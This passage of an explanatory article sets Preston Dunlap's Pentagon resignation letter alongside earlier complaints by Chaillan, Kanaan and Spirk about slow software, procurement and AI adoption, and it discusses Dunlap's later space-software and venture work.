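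Reporters mostly treated the letter as the latest in a series. The South China Morning Post headlined its article *Third US defence department official resigns*. ClearanceJobs wrote that "it all started" with Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force software chief, in September 2021, and included Michael Kanaan's "fix our computers" letter of January 2022. Kanaan, though, was still director of operations for an Air Force AI programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

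Chaillan's departure was much more obviously a protest than that of Dunlap, who had stayed a year longer than he first agreed to. Chaillan wrote that he was "tired of continuously chasing support and money" and that his office had no funding for that year or the next, according to Task & Purpose's *Viral letter begging the military to 'fix our computers' reaches Pentagon leaders*. He also told the Financial Times that the United States was losing the AI race to China, a stronger claim than Dunlap's warning that it risked losing its edge. In April 2022, David Spirk, the Pentagon's outgoing chief data officer, urged faster work to counter rivals' military use of AI and quantum science. The people in charge of software, data and architecture all complained about speed, though three senior departures in eight months don't prove an exodus.

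Kanaan's complaint was the most modest and got the most useful answers. He had spent an hour waiting to log on, and he called this "a priority problem", not a money problem. Lauren Knausenberger, the Air Force's chief information officer, sympathised but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that there wasn't enough money to fix everything at once. She said many of the machines were slow because they had old-fashioned spinning hard drives and ran two security packages, which took up computing power. The Air Force had bought them about four years earlier, in a rush to move to Windows 10, under a rule that favoured the cheapest acceptable offer. An official can change a purchasing rule or remove a duplicate program, but a complaint about "gravity" is much harder to act on. Knausenberger also wanted people to call the help desk more often.

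Roza thought Dunlap differed from these predecessors because he left a detailed list of ways to beat the bureaucracy. The contrast is mostly fair, although ClearanceJobs credits Chaillan with offering advice too. A successor could act on Dunlap's advice to buy commercial technology or use fewer isolated contracts. The first step of his plan, "shock the system," is the least developed, and Roza found it short on specifics. It is mainly advice to be more like Dunlap, and it would be hard to follow without a sponsor as senior as Will Roper.

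### Dunlap's next job

Dunlap told Bloomberg that he planned to start a space software company working with satellites, data and AI. Such a company would benefit if the Pentagon followed his recommendations to buy more commercial technology, hire several suppliers at a time and make more use of venture capital. Readers have good reason to discount his promise that the results would amaze them.

Dunlap's business ties are not a good reason to dismiss the letter. He had been pushing for short contracts and frequent competition since at least early 2020, when GAO described his plans, and he disclosed the company in the interview that broke the news of his resignation. Outsiders can also check many of his claims, such as those about missing authority and late deliveries. His ties to industry were not unusual either, as Kendall had worked with defence contractors before returning to government.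 Dunlap later founded a firm called Arkenstone Ventures, according to the Defense Unicorns podcast *Disrupting for Impact with Preston Dunlap*, where he talked about how much innovators need senior officials to protect them.
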